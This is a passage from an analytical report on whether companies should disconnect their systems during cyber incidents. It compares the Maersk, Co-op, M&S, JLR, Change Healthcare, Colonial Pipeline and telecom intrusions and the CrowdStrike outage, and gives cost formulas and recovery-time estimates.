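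Meanwhile, the attack disrupted 17 of Maersk's port terminals. At the one in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the gate system that told lorry drivers where to go stopped working, and the port police began to turn them away. Maersk did not know what was in its containers, so staff had to check by hand. Medicines that could spoil were among the most urgent. Maersk Line was briefly unable to accept electronic bookings on its own systems, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Employees organised the work through WhatsApp groups on their own phones.

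The ships still sailed, which kept the losses down. Snabe said volume fell by 20% during the ten days. Banks said 95% of containers arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards. He credits this to the company's openness about what had happened. A business that operates entirely on computers, such as a bank, could not have carried on this way.

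Estimates of the total cost have grown. Maersk's first figure, in August 2017, was $200 million to $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). By the third quarter it was $250 million to $300 million, which Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge* describes as the effect on profit. In 2019 Banks put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 he gave a figure of $700 million that excluded lost revenue. Together, his figures come to more than $1 billion, over three times what Maersk told its investors. The larger sum may include new systems that Maersk would have bought anyway. The figure given to investors is safer to rely on, since the company had to answer for it. None of these totals includes the hauliers' lost days or the cost to Maersk's customers.

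The attackers lost very little. They couldn't control the worm after releasing it, and it also damaged companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. About a week after the attack, armed Ukrainian police raided Linkos Group's offices and seized the update server, which the worm no longer depended on by then.

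## Co-op, Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025: disconnecting early or late

Maersk had minutes to react because a worm spread the attack. The people who broke into two British retailers in spring 2025 worked more slowly. Co-op, a member-owned group known mainly for its food shops, shut down part of its own network before the attackers could run ransomware, which is malware that encrypts files so attackers can demand payment for the key. Marks and Spencer (M&S), which sells food and clothing, also took systems offline, but only after the attackers had done far more damage than at Co-op. Both companies answered MPs' questions on 8 July 2025, and the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) is the fullest public account of either attack.

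### Co-op's two shutdowns

On Friday 25 April someone impersonated a Co-op employee, answered several security questions and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later the attacker began to misuse the account. Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital officer, said that security software restricted the account and alerted his staff within minutes. They spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts and trying to limit what the attackers could do. By Sunday they had restricted remote access to the network, which stopped some employees from working from home.

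This blocked the attackers' way in, but they had left a foothold. On Thursday 1 May, Co-op saw software inside its network trying to reach a website that the attackers controlled, which is how ransomware would normally arrive. Co-op's defences blocked the addresses they recognised as hostile. Elsey did not think this was enough, because with 4,000 website contacts a minute to watch, one address might be missing from the list. His team therefore stopped all communication in the affected part of the network.

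They then found that the problem had spread to several "main controllers", as Elsey called them, which were probably domain controllers like the ones Maersk lost. Co-op kept the block in place for about a week while it rebuilt roughly 40 key systems, and restored service after about 14 days.

Co-op's witnesses did not describe anyone pulling a cable, so the block was probably made in network settings, which an intruder with enough rights can reverse. The block held, which suggests that the attackers did not control the network equipment. Co-op could block a whole zone without interrupting sales because it had divided its network beforehand. The payment systems were air-gapped, and the shops and the online business ran on separate segments.

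But the shops had less to sell. Depot staff went back to paper, and Co-op had to decide which shops to supply first, including those on Scottish islands where customers have no other supermarket nearby. Employees told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the shelves would take weeks to fill even if the logistics systems came back immediately. The legal services business stopped taking new clients because Elsey's team had locked the methods its staff used to log in. Independent co-operative societies that had not been attacked also ran short of goods because they buy through the group.

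### Two days over Easter

The attackers got into M&S on 17 April, eight days before the break-in at Co-op. They again impersonated someone, and their route in involved an outside company. M&S noticed late on the afternoon of Easter Saturday, 19 April, and its crisis team met at ten that night. M&S stopped taking online orders on 25 April, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts*.

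M&S shut down systems itself as a defence. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that Co-op had done the same, "probably more radically than we did". Another M&S witness said that more than half of the company's systems were unaffected at the height of the attack. So the two companies responded in much the same way, and differed mainly in how far the attackers had got before the shutdowns.

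M&S has said little about that. Norman named DragonForce, a ransomware operation, as one of those involved, but he did not say that the attackers had encrypted anything. Outside experts had long assumed that they had, and M&S had not corrected them, according to the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*. Norman did say that by the time an attacker makes contact, which at M&S was about a week after the break-in, they already have enough access to force a rebuild of the systems. He also said that M&S's mixture of old and new systems made it harder to divide the network into compartments.

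Early in the rebuild, M&S required everyone working on its systems to be inside a protected data centre. Norman admitted that this took longer than using contractors around the world. But the attackers had got in by pretending to be employees, and they couldn't do that at a data centre without sending someone in person.

### What each company lost

The table compares the two companies' losses. The Co-op figures come mainly from its own results, which attribute the losses to its "protective action" (Co-op, 2026). They replace a half-year figure of £206 million in lost sales, which teiss and others reported. For M&S, Sharecast News' *M&S profits slump 25% after cyber attack hits sales* (2026) gives the lost profit, the insurance payout and the types of data stolen, and Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026) gives the cost of dealing with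 the incident. The spending figures are card data that Computer Weekly reported.

| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Time from break-in to detection | about an hour | two days |
| Main disruption | about two weeks | seven weeks without online clothing orders |
| Fall in customers' daily spending | 11% over the first 30 days | 22% during the incident |
| Lost sales | £285 million | no comparable figure |
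| Lost profit | £86 million | about £300 million |
| One-off costs | £21 million | £131 million |
| Insurance payout | none of significance expected | £100 million |
| Personal data copied | names, contact details and dates of birth | the same, plus online order histories |

The attackers took the data of all 6.5 million Co-op members, according to City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026). Norman told MPs that M&S has 40 million customers, but did not say how many had their data copied.

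Disconnecting early did not protect the data of Co-op's members, and it is hard to see how it could have. A name, address, phone number and date of birth take up perhaps 200 bytes, so 6.5 million records come to about 1.3 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second line can carry in under two minutes. Co-op would have had to stop the attacker almost as soon as the copying began, but it did not establish that any data had been copied until 2 May, a week after the break-in.

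Lost profit and one-off costs together came to £107 million at Co-op, about 0.9% of a year's sales, and about £431 million at M&S, about 3.1%. Company size explains little of the gap, since M&S had sales of about £13.9 billion in the year before the attack and Co-op had £11.3 billion.

Co-op's decision was sensible, but its margins are thin, and the attack cost it a larger share of its annual profit than M&S lost. Co-op's underlying operating profit in 2024 was only £131 million, according to the results table in Retail Times, so the attack cost it about 80% of a year's profit. For M&S the share was about 44% before insurance. Co-op made an underlying loss of £126 million before tax in 2025, though in its own table it attributes only about half of the fall from the previous year to the attack.

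In June 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that the insurance industry set up to measure the cost of cyber attacks in Britain, estimated the total for both retailers and their partners at £270 million to £440 million. It based this range partly on M&S's own £300 million estimate, so the range does not independently confirm that figure. The companies' later results add up to about £538 million before insurance, which is above the range even though it leaves out their suppliers.

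### "They yanked their own plug"

In May 2025 people who claimed to have carried out the Marks and Spencer and Co-op attacks contacted the BBC. They said that Co-op's network had never suffered ransomware, and complained that the company had "yanked their own plug - tanking sales, burning logistics, and torching shareholder value".

The attackers' income depends on companies paying, so they benefit if the next victim believes that disconnecting costs more than a ransom. Their view of what the shutdown did to Co-op's business is therefore very weak evidence. Their line about shareholders also sounds like a stock phrase, because Co-op belongs to its members and has no listed shares.

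The attackers' admission that the ransomware failed deserves more weight, since it makes them look less capable. Co-op's general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, told MPs two months later that the company had prevented the ransomware from running. That claim makes Co-op's management look competent, so the company also had a reason to make it. But the two sides had opposite interests and gave the same account, and public evidence of a failed attack is seldom much stronger than that.

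The attackers and Elsey disagreed about how long the attackers had been inside Co-op's systems. The attackers boasted that they "spent a while seated in their network", whereas Elsey dated the account reset to an hour before the first alert. Both could be partly right, because the software that Co-op found on 1 May had gone unnoticed for up to six days. If the attackers had been there much longer, the success of Co-op's quick response would owe more to luck, since they could have launched the ransomware before Co-op noticed them.

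### How much the timing explains

Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force told the BBC that Co-op had chosen to disrupt its own operations immediately to avoid a longer disruption by criminals, and that this seemed to have been a good decision. That is probably right, but two companies are too few to tell from the table how much disconnecting early saved.

About a third of M&S's clothing and home sales are online, compared with about 6% of Co-op's total sales, according to the credit rating agency S&P Global (2025). CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre attributed M&S's larger loss partly to its greater reliance on online sales, its own-brand products and its complicated distribution. M&S's suppliers could not easily sell its own-label chilled food to anyone else.

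Norman said that M&S lost about £10 million in profit for each week without online trading, so seven weeks cost about £70 million. Without that loss, the attack would still have cost M&S about 2.6% of a year's sales, nearly three times Co-op's share. This rough comparison overstates the difference that timing could explain, because online trading did not return to normal as soon as orders resumed.

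Co-op may also have been more alert. M&S's troubles had been in the news for three days when the attackers reached Co-op. Elsey said his team had tried to get in touch with M&S but did not know what had happened there until after they had contained the threat. Kendal-Ward added that they knew from the media that M&S had been disrupted. Co-op's board had also rehearsed this exact scenario. Kendal-Ward thought the most useful part of the preparation was settling how people would make decisions under pressure.

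Nobody outside the gang knows what it intended. If Co-op had stayed connected, the gang might have encrypted less than Co-op feared, or spread further than it did at M&S. Harrods, the London department store, shut off some of its systems on 1 May after it was also attacked, but the Cyber Monitoring Centre left Harrods out of its estimate because too little information was public. Companies that disconnect in time and say nothing rarely become case studies, so there may be many more successful disconnections, and many more needless ones, than are publicly known.

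### Jaguar Land Rover: five weeks without cars

Both retailers could trade by hand for a while. M&S's general counsel advised other companies to be able to run on pen and paper. Elsey thought relying on paper was no longer sustainable, and wanted a separate, air-gapped set of systems to keep core services going. Norman said banks pay for such reserves, perhaps three times the cloud capacity they need, but a retailer can't really afford to.

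A car factory has less to fall back on, because the production line stops if the right part does not arrive at the right moment. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident* reports that staff at Jaguar Land Rover's (JLR's) Halewood plant received an email early on Monday 1 September 2025 telling them not to come in. The next day JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) said that the company had responded immediately to a cyber incident by "proactively shutting down our systems". Production stayed down for five weeks.

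The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the JLR attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* calls it the most economically damaging cyber event Britain has had. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), the Centre estimated that Britain built nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles a week during the shutdown and that JLR's British operations lost £108 million a week. Over five weeks that comes to £540 million, more than a quarter of the total, excluding the losses of suppliers left without a buyer.

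Much of this loss came from machines that JLR itself had switched off, but it is hard to tell how much of it the company could have avoided. JLR has not said how far the attackers had got by 1 September, so the shutdown may have been early, like Co-op's, or may have come after the damage. The Centre warned that its estimate could rise if the attack turned out to have affected the factories' control systems. In that case the production lines would have stopped anyway, but otherwise the worldwide shutdown prevented an unknown amount of damage at a very large known cost.

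Co-op also acted quickly, and restored service in two weeks. One likely reason it recovered faster than JLR is that it could block one zone, whereas JLR shut down global systems and had to restart them in sequence. On 23 September JLR extended the production pause to 1 October. Two days later it announced that it could again process invoices in volume and that its parts centre was returning to full operation. Car production then resumed in phases, and full recovery was not expected before January 2026.

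With its invoicing down, JLR fell behind on payments to suppliers, many of them small firms that depended on its orders. In October JLR (2025) began offering qualifying suppliers cash up front. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect a supply chain of about 104,000 jobs, according to Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*.

The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that JLR itself bore over half of the £1.9 billion, which leaves less than £950 million for everyone else. Later in the year The Independent (2025) put the cost to JLR at about £200 million, a figure that probably covers direct expenses but not lost production. The company had not renewed its cyber insurance. Its suppliers had no say in the decision to shut down and could not have ended the shutdown sooner.

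## Change Healthcare and the US telephone networks: systems that others depend on

In February 2024 hospitals and pharmacies across the United States were in the same position as Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, after UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest healthcare company, disconnected Change Healthcare, a subsidiary that handles medical bills. Later that year American telephone companies found Chinese state-backed intruders in their networks and kept the networks running. Both decisions were defensible, but they mostly affected people who had no part in making them.

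### Nine days inside Change Healthcare

The subsidiary, Change Healthcare, is a clearinghouse. It passes information and money between healthcare providers and insurers. When a pharmacist fills a prescription, the clearinghouse checks that the patient has cover, sends the claim to the insurer and passes back the answer. Change processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack* reports that it processes one in three US claims. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate Finance Committee that it handles about 6% of all payments (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). The figures are compatible because a clearinghouse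 can handle a claim without handling the money.

On 12 February the attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote access portal at Change that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth's rules required one, but it had bought Change in late 2022 and had not yet brought the portal's old server up to standard, according to the company's written answers to the senators, *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. The attackers then gained control of more powerful accounts and reached a domain controller, the kind of server that Maersk lost in 2017. Between 17 and 20 February they copied patients' data. On the morning of 21 February they encrypted Change's systems with ransomware.

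UnitedHealth says it noticed the intruders only then. It did not know how they had got in, so it cut the connections to all of Change's data centres. Witty called this "extremely disruptive" but right. The company has published no clock times, only words such as "immediately", so outsiders can't tell whether the cut took minutes or hours.

UnitedHealth Group's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors dated 22 February, attributed the attack on Change to a suspected nation-state group, but the attackers were a criminal gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat. On the same day Change said that the disruption would last "at least through the day", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UnitedHealth suspects 'nation-state' behind Change outage*, but it took until 7 March for 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change to be able to process claims again. In early May Change's payment processing was still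 at 86% of its earlier level.

### What the disconnection saved

Witty told the senators that the disconnection "worked", because there was no evidence that the malware had spread to the rest of UnitedHealth or to any customer. That is good evidence that the attack stopped at Change, but weaker evidence that the disconnection was the reason. The gang may never have had a way into the parent company's network, or may not have wanted one. Still, UnitedHealth could not have known that on the morning of 21 February, and the attackers had access to Change's domain controller.

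The disconnection came too late to protect the data, which the thieves had finished copying the day before. PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* reports that the company eventually put the number of people affected at about 192.7 million. Witty decided to pay a ransom, which The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing* puts at $22 million, and said he was guided by the need to protect people's health information. Someone still posted 22 screenshots, allegedly from the stolen files, on the dark web for about a week.

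Disconnecting also came too late for the systems that the gang had encrypted. They would have been down even if UnitedHealth had disconnected nothing, so the shutdown added only the disruption from taking down systems that still worked. The company has not said how many working systems it shut down. Much of the commentary on the attack blames the shutdown for the whole outage, which overstates its effect.

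As at Maersk, keeping copies of critical services in separate places did not prevent the outage, but Change had usable backups from before the attack. UnitedHealth rebuilt the systems on an entirely separate network, changed passwords and encryption keys, and scanned each service with products from at least two outside suppliers before putting it back into use. It also gave Change's staff about 11,000 clean devices. The company then offered customers outside security reports to persuade them to reconnect.

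### The hospitals' losses

The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals between 9 and 12 March, when pharmacies were working again but many medical claims were still not going through. Nearly 1,000 hospitals responded.

- 94% reported some financial impact, and 82% an impact on cash flow.
- Of those with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more.
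- 74% reported a direct impact on patient care. Nearly 40% said that patients had difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were delayed.
- 67% found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse.

If the percentages apply to 1,000 hospitals, about 490 were each missing at least $1 million a day, or roughly half a billion dollars a day together. The association lobbies for hospitals, and the worst-hit hospitals had the most reason to reply, so the survey probably overstates the average. It also leaves out doctors' practices and pharmacies.

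Most of this money was late rather than lost, which greatly reduces the cost to providers that can borrow. Suppose a hospital goes without $1 million a day for 60 days and then receives all $60 million at once. Its average shortfall is $30 million, and borrowing that for 60 days at 8% interest costs about $400,000, less than 1% of the delayed sum. A large hospital can absorb that, but a small clinic that cannot borrow may have to cut services or close. In a written question to Witty, one senator described a Texas health centre with $14 million in unpaid claims, and another that had stopped offering dental care to make ends meet.

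Senators reported that some patients had also skipped refills or paid cash because pharmacies could not confirm their insurance. Until 15 April, UnitedHealth's insurance arm waived advance approval for most outpatient services in its Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover older people. It said it could not do the same for Medicaid or employers' plans because states and employers make that decision.

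### UnitedHealth's bill and its loans

The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, about 0.8% of its $400 billion revenue, according to its annual results (UnitedHealth Group, 2025). The response, including help for care providers, cost $2.22 billion, and lost business cost $867 million. Optum Insight, the division that bore all the lost business, took in only 1% less than in 2023. Healthcare Dive links the company's lower annual profit to the attack and to weaker insurance earnings, but the company lost far more, $8.3 billion, on selling its South American businesses than it did from the attack.

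The company also lent money, without interest or fees, to providers who were waiting for payment. By 15 May it had advanced about $7 billion to more than 14,000 of them, an average of about $500,000 each. It lent $9.03 billion in 2024 as a whole, and providers repaid $4.51 billion that year. They repaid another $1.68 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC*, a copy of the company's accounts. Providers still owe about $2.8 billion, less anything that UnitedHealth has written off.

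These loans moved part of the cost of the outage back to UnitedHealth, the company that had caused it, since it gave up the interest and took the risk that some borrowers would not repay. This was an unusual step that few companies could afford. But the loans did not cover the staff time spent on workarounds, and the borrowers were still in debt when the outage ended. Democratic senators Wyden and Warren later wrote to UnitedHealth about its collection methods, which one provider had compared to a loan shark's. Their letter also cites complaints from doctors that the company had unexpectedly demanded immediate repayment of large sums. UnitedHealth had told the Senate that providers would have 45 business days to repay once their claims were back to normal. Both accounts can be true if the company and the doctors disagreed about when claims had returned to normal.

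### Why the telephone companies stayed connected

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that US officials say works for the Chinese state. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the group had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied customers' call records. They said it had also intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and taken information about court-ordered surveillance. By the end of December the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims.

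The companies owned their routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network, and their technicians could reach all of them. No American telephone company responded by shutting down its network.

The first difficulty was finding the compromised machines. The intruders mostly logged in with real passwords and used functions the routers already had, so there was little malware to look for. Cisco Talos described one network where they kept access for more than three years. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, said a single administrator's account at one company had given access to more than 100,000 routers.

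The footholds were also hard to remove by replacing hardware. In August 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries published a joint advisory on the intruders' methods. The intruders had changed the routers' settings, for instance by opening extra login ports and building hidden tunnels for traffic, and had captured administrators' passwords as these crossed the network. A technician who replaces a router and loads its saved settings onto the new one may put the foothold back.

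The advisory also warns against removing intruders piecemeal, because a partial response can alert them while they still have other ways in. It recommends finding all of their access and then closing it at once, which is the opposite of what UnitedHealth did. This is probably the right approach for spies. Someone who wants to listen for years has no reason to destroy the network, so defenders lose less by waiting a few weeks than they would with a ransomware gang. During those weeks, however, the spies continue to listen to people who do not know about it.

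Shutting down a telephone network for even one day would be severely disruptive. On 22 February 2024, the day after UnitedHealth disconnected Change, a configuration mistake at AT&T took down its mobile network for about 12 hours. The Federal Communications Commission found that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Removing the intruders from one large network would take much longer than 12 hours.

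Smaller disconnections were possible. In November 2024 T-Mobile said that it had detected attempts to enter its systems from another telephone company's network and had cut its link to that company. It could do this with little disruption because it had other routes for the traffic. T-Mobile added that the other company might still be compromised, so the cut protected only T-Mobile's customers.

### Contained, but perhaps not gone

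At the end of 2024 AT&T said it could detect no activity by state-backed hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the incident. US officials have been more cautious. In December 2024 CISA said it could not predict when the companies would be completely rid of the intruders. A month earlier Senator Mark Warner, a former telecoms investor who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had said that removing them could mean physically replacing thousands of old routers and switches.

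In mid-2025 Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the group as "largely contained" and dormant in the networks, which implies it was still there. In February 2026 the FBI still described the threat as ongoing. That month Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had not let Congress see the security assessments that the firm Mandiant had done for them.

The companies' statements are carefully worded. One would expect them to detect no activity whether the intruders had left or were dormant. The companies have an interest in reassuring customers, while officials who want stricter rules have some interest in alarming them. Outsiders can't tell whether the intruders are gone without seeing the assessments, so it is safest to assume that some access remains.

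### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, had even less information when it decided to shut down. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a control room computer. A little over an hour later, staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that the company did not know how far the attackers had got and wanted to keep them out of the systems that run the pipeline.

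Colonial paid the gang, DarkSide, about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered bitcoin worth roughly half that. The pipeline restarted on the evening of 12 May, after a shutdown of more than five days. By then, thousands of filling stations in the south-east had run out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. With hindsight the shutdown may have been unnecessary, but the decision can only be judged by what people knew in the hour they took to make it. An attacker with control of the pumps and valves could have caused a spill or an explosion, and Blount could not rule that out. Colonial seems more open to criticism for having no quick way to check whether the office network and the pipeline controls were still separate.

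### A rule for deciding

All three companies had to weigh the risk of an attack against the cost of being offline. A simple rule is to disconnect when

p × L > c × d

Here p is the chance that the intruder strikes before the defenders can remove it quietly, L is the loss that disconnecting would avert, c is the cost of each day offline and d is the number of days offline. L excludes anything the intruder has already stolen or destroyed. At Change on 21 February, L was the damage the gang could still do to the rest of UnitedHealth and its customers.

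An invented payments firm loses $2 million for each day it is offline. Its engineers think they could disconnect, clean up and return in 10 days. If the intruder strikes first, the firm will be offline for 40 days and spend $100 million on rebuilding, so the loss L is 40 × 2 + 100 = $180 million. The engineers estimate the probability p of this at 15%. The expected loss p × L is then $27 million, and the cost of disconnecting, c × d, is $20 million, so the firm should disconnect. The break-even value of p is 20 / 180, or about 11%.

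Now suppose the firm's customers lose another $18 million for each day it is offline. The table shows how the answer depends on whose losses the firm counts.

| Losses counted | p × L | c × d | Break-even p | Decision at p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $27 million | $20 million | 11% | disconnect |
| Also customers' losses from the shutdown | $27 million | $200 million | over 100% | stay connected |
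| Also customers' losses from an attack | $135 million | $200 million | 22% | stay connected |
| Also $500 million of harm from data the intruder has yet to steal | $210 million | $200 million | 14% | disconnect |

The second row counts what customers lose if the firm disconnects but leaves out the larger loss they would suffer if the intruder struck, because the firm would then be offline for 40 days instead of 10. This mistake is easy to make, and complaints about losses from a shutdown often contain it.

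The third row corrects this, and the firm should still stay connected. If x is the customers' daily loss in millions, the firm should disconnect when

p × (100 + 40 × (2 + x)) > 10 × (2 + x)

As x grows, the $100 million for rebuilding matters less, and the condition approaches p > 10 / 40. When outsiders bear nearly all of the cost, the decision depends mostly on the chance of an attack and on how much longer an outage from an attack would last than the planned one. A firm that considers only its own losses disconnects when the chance of an attack exceeds 11%, but its customers would want it to wait until the chance was nearly 25%.

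In the fourth row, the firm's neglect of outsiders has the opposite effect. The intruder would harm people whose records the firm holds, and the firm would pay for little of that harm. A telephone company with spies in its network, for example, loses almost nothing while they listen. It therefore has little reason of its own to interrupt service, and the people whose calls are being intercepted have no say in the decision.

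The rule treats disconnection as all or nothing, but a company that has divided its network, as Co-op had, can disconnect one part at a much lower c. The rule also assumes that disconnecting removes the intruder. If the chance of that is only q, the left side becomes q × p × L. For a telephone company that replaces one router while the intruder holds passwords to thousands of others, q is close to zero.

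d is usually the hardest number to estimate. Change's first public estimate was a day or more, but its pharmacy service took 15 days to restore. In the example, the firm's own break-even point of 11% doubles if cleaning up takes 20 days instead of 10. Colonial could not easily have tried a short shutdown either, because it had to check a very long pipeline before restarting. Where a company can reconnect within an hour or two, cutting the link before investigating does little harm, even if p is low.

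### Making a shutdown affordable

Customers can lower c themselves by keeping another supplier ready. During the outage, UnitedHealth sent many of Change's customers to competitors and moved some to a backup system run by its Optum division. It now advises customers to have at least two alternative channels for claims. But a hospital that has to find and connect to a second clearinghouse during an emergency does so at the same time as thousands of others. In the survey, 81% of hospitals found their workarounds only somewhat successful, and another 11% found them unsuccessful.

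A hospital with a second supplier has to pay for it even in years without an attack. Having one also makes it easier for the first supplier to disconnect, which benefits that supplier's other customers. Individual hospitals therefore have less reason to pay than hospitals do as a group, and the same would be true of firms that come to rely on one AI service. If regulators or large insurers required a tested alternative, a clearinghouse could disconnect at the first sign of an intruder without first working out which clinics would run out of money.

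## The CrowdStrike and Facebook outages: how long hands-on repair takes

Change Healthcare at first greatly underestimated how long its outage would last, as companies often do. One reason is that some repairs need a person at the machine. Two accidents give a rough lower limit on how long such repairs take. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of Windows computers, and in October 2021 Facebook cut itself off from its own data centres. In both cases the data was intact and nobody was working against the repair crews. After an attack, the crews would also have had to look for any access the attacker still had and perhaps wipe every disk.

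### A mistake that lasted 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows, where it can monitor other programs. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon a small configuration file to help it detect new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), Falcon expected 20 fields of data and the update provided 21. Falcon then tried to read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again at every restart because Falcon reloaded the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, but computers that kept crashing could not stay online long enough to receive the correction.

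Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributes the wide disruption to the many critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run. The timing probably mattered too, because only computers that were online during those 78 minutes received the file, and it was just after midnight in New York. The update therefore missed office PCs that were switched off for the night but reached servers that run around the clock.

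### Repairing one computer

CrowdStrike's instructions for a single machine came down to a few steps:

1. Restart the computer, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. Some machines download the corrected file before they crash, and need nothing more.
2. If it crashes again, start Windows in safe mode, which loads only the essentials.
3. If the disk is encrypted, type in its recovery key.
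4. Find the CrowdStrike folder and delete the faulty file.
5. Restart normally.

The first step was enough for some devices, so TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* overstated the problem a little when it reported that every device needed a manual restart in safe mode. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. On 23 July, the fifth day of the outage, it changed a setting on its own servers that could rescue some crashing machines if they had a good connection.

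Administrators could repair rented servers in a data centre without visiting them. They could detach the failed server's virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back. This worked because the cloud provider's controls run outside the failed server. Employees at home could repair their laptops themselves by following a video, if their IT department told them to.

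The recovery key was a bigger obstacle. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, protects the data on a stolen laptop. Its recovery key is 48 digits long and few people have theirs to hand, so organisations usually store the keys centrally. CrowdStrike published separate manuals for retrieving them from Microsoft's cloud, from Active Directory (the accounts system that domain controllers run) and from several management products. Domain controllers are Windows servers, so if an organisation kept its keys there and also ran Falcon there, technicians had to repair those servers before they could get the keys. If a server's own disk was encrypted and its key was stored nowhere else, they had no way to get it. CrowdStrike also added guidance on recovering machines without a key, which suggests that some customers could not get at theirs, but there is no public count of them.

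Technicians also had to work out which machines had crashed, because crashed computers and switched-off ones both stop making contact. CrowdStrike's *Dashboards to identify Windows hosts impacted by the content update defect* (2024) told customers to start with computers that had last made contact between 04:00 and 05:30 UTC on 19 July. The company warned that this list included some false positives, and the list also showed machines with older versions of Falcon that the fault did not affect.

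Criminals exploited the outage, although they had not caused it. By 22 July CrowdStrike had found a fake recovery manual that installed software for stealing data, and it later found a fake tool for reporting Falcon crashes. When thousands of people are hurriedly following repair instructions from the internet, attackers can publish fake ones.

### Two million hours

If each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes to repair, the work would take about 2.1 million hours. Shared among 100,000 technicians, that is 21 hours each, or just under three working days. Both the 15 minutes and the 100,000 technicians are assumptions. A technician in a room full of PCs can restart several at once, but one slow machine with a missing recovery key can take a whole afternoon.

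Travel adds to this. A simple formula for the time a repair takes is

T = D + (m × t + s × v) / w

Here m is the number of machines, t the time to repair each one, s the number of sites, v the travel time to each site and w the number of technicians. D is the delay before anyone can start, for instance because nobody can find the keys or open the door. The table leaves out D and assumes an hour's travel to each site.

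| Machines at each site | Time per machine, including travel | Hours per technician | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| no travel | 15 minutes | 21 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 15.6 minutes | 22 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 30 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 75 minutes | 106 | 13.3 |

Travel adds little to the repair time for an office block, but for a ticket machine at a rural station, getting there takes four times as long as the repair. Repairs at a remote site may require a flight or a security pass, or depend on a local contractor who has never seen the equipment. An attacker would therefore slow recovery more by hitting small unstaffed sites, as in the attack on the Polish wind and solar farms, than by hitting large offices.

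The actual recovery took longer than 21 hours, though not by a huge margin. Some systems were back within hours. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (copies of Falcon) were online by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, compared with before the faulty update almost six days earlier. By the same time on 29 July, the figure was about 99%. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so after that it was no longer possible to tell from this figure how many machines were still broken.

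These percentages count every Windows computer that runs Falcon, including those that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was for the affected customers. If every Falcon computer had crashed, the 3% still offline would be about 255,000 machines. If only half had crashed, the 3% would be about 510,000, or 6% of the roughly 8.5 million that crashed.

Nobody has published how many people did the work. If each machine had taken one person 15 minutes, about 44,000 people working eight hours a day could have finished in six days. They would have been spread over thousands of organisations, many of which wanted the same outside help. A firm that is attacked alone can borrow staff more easily, as Maersk did for its ten-day rebuild, but it usually has to do far more at each machine than delete one file.

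### Delta's five days

Airlines that received the same faulty file recovered at very different speeds. United Airlines said late on the Friday evening that most of its systems had recovered, according to the trade news site CRN. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. That August, it told investors the disruption had cost it $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra expenses.

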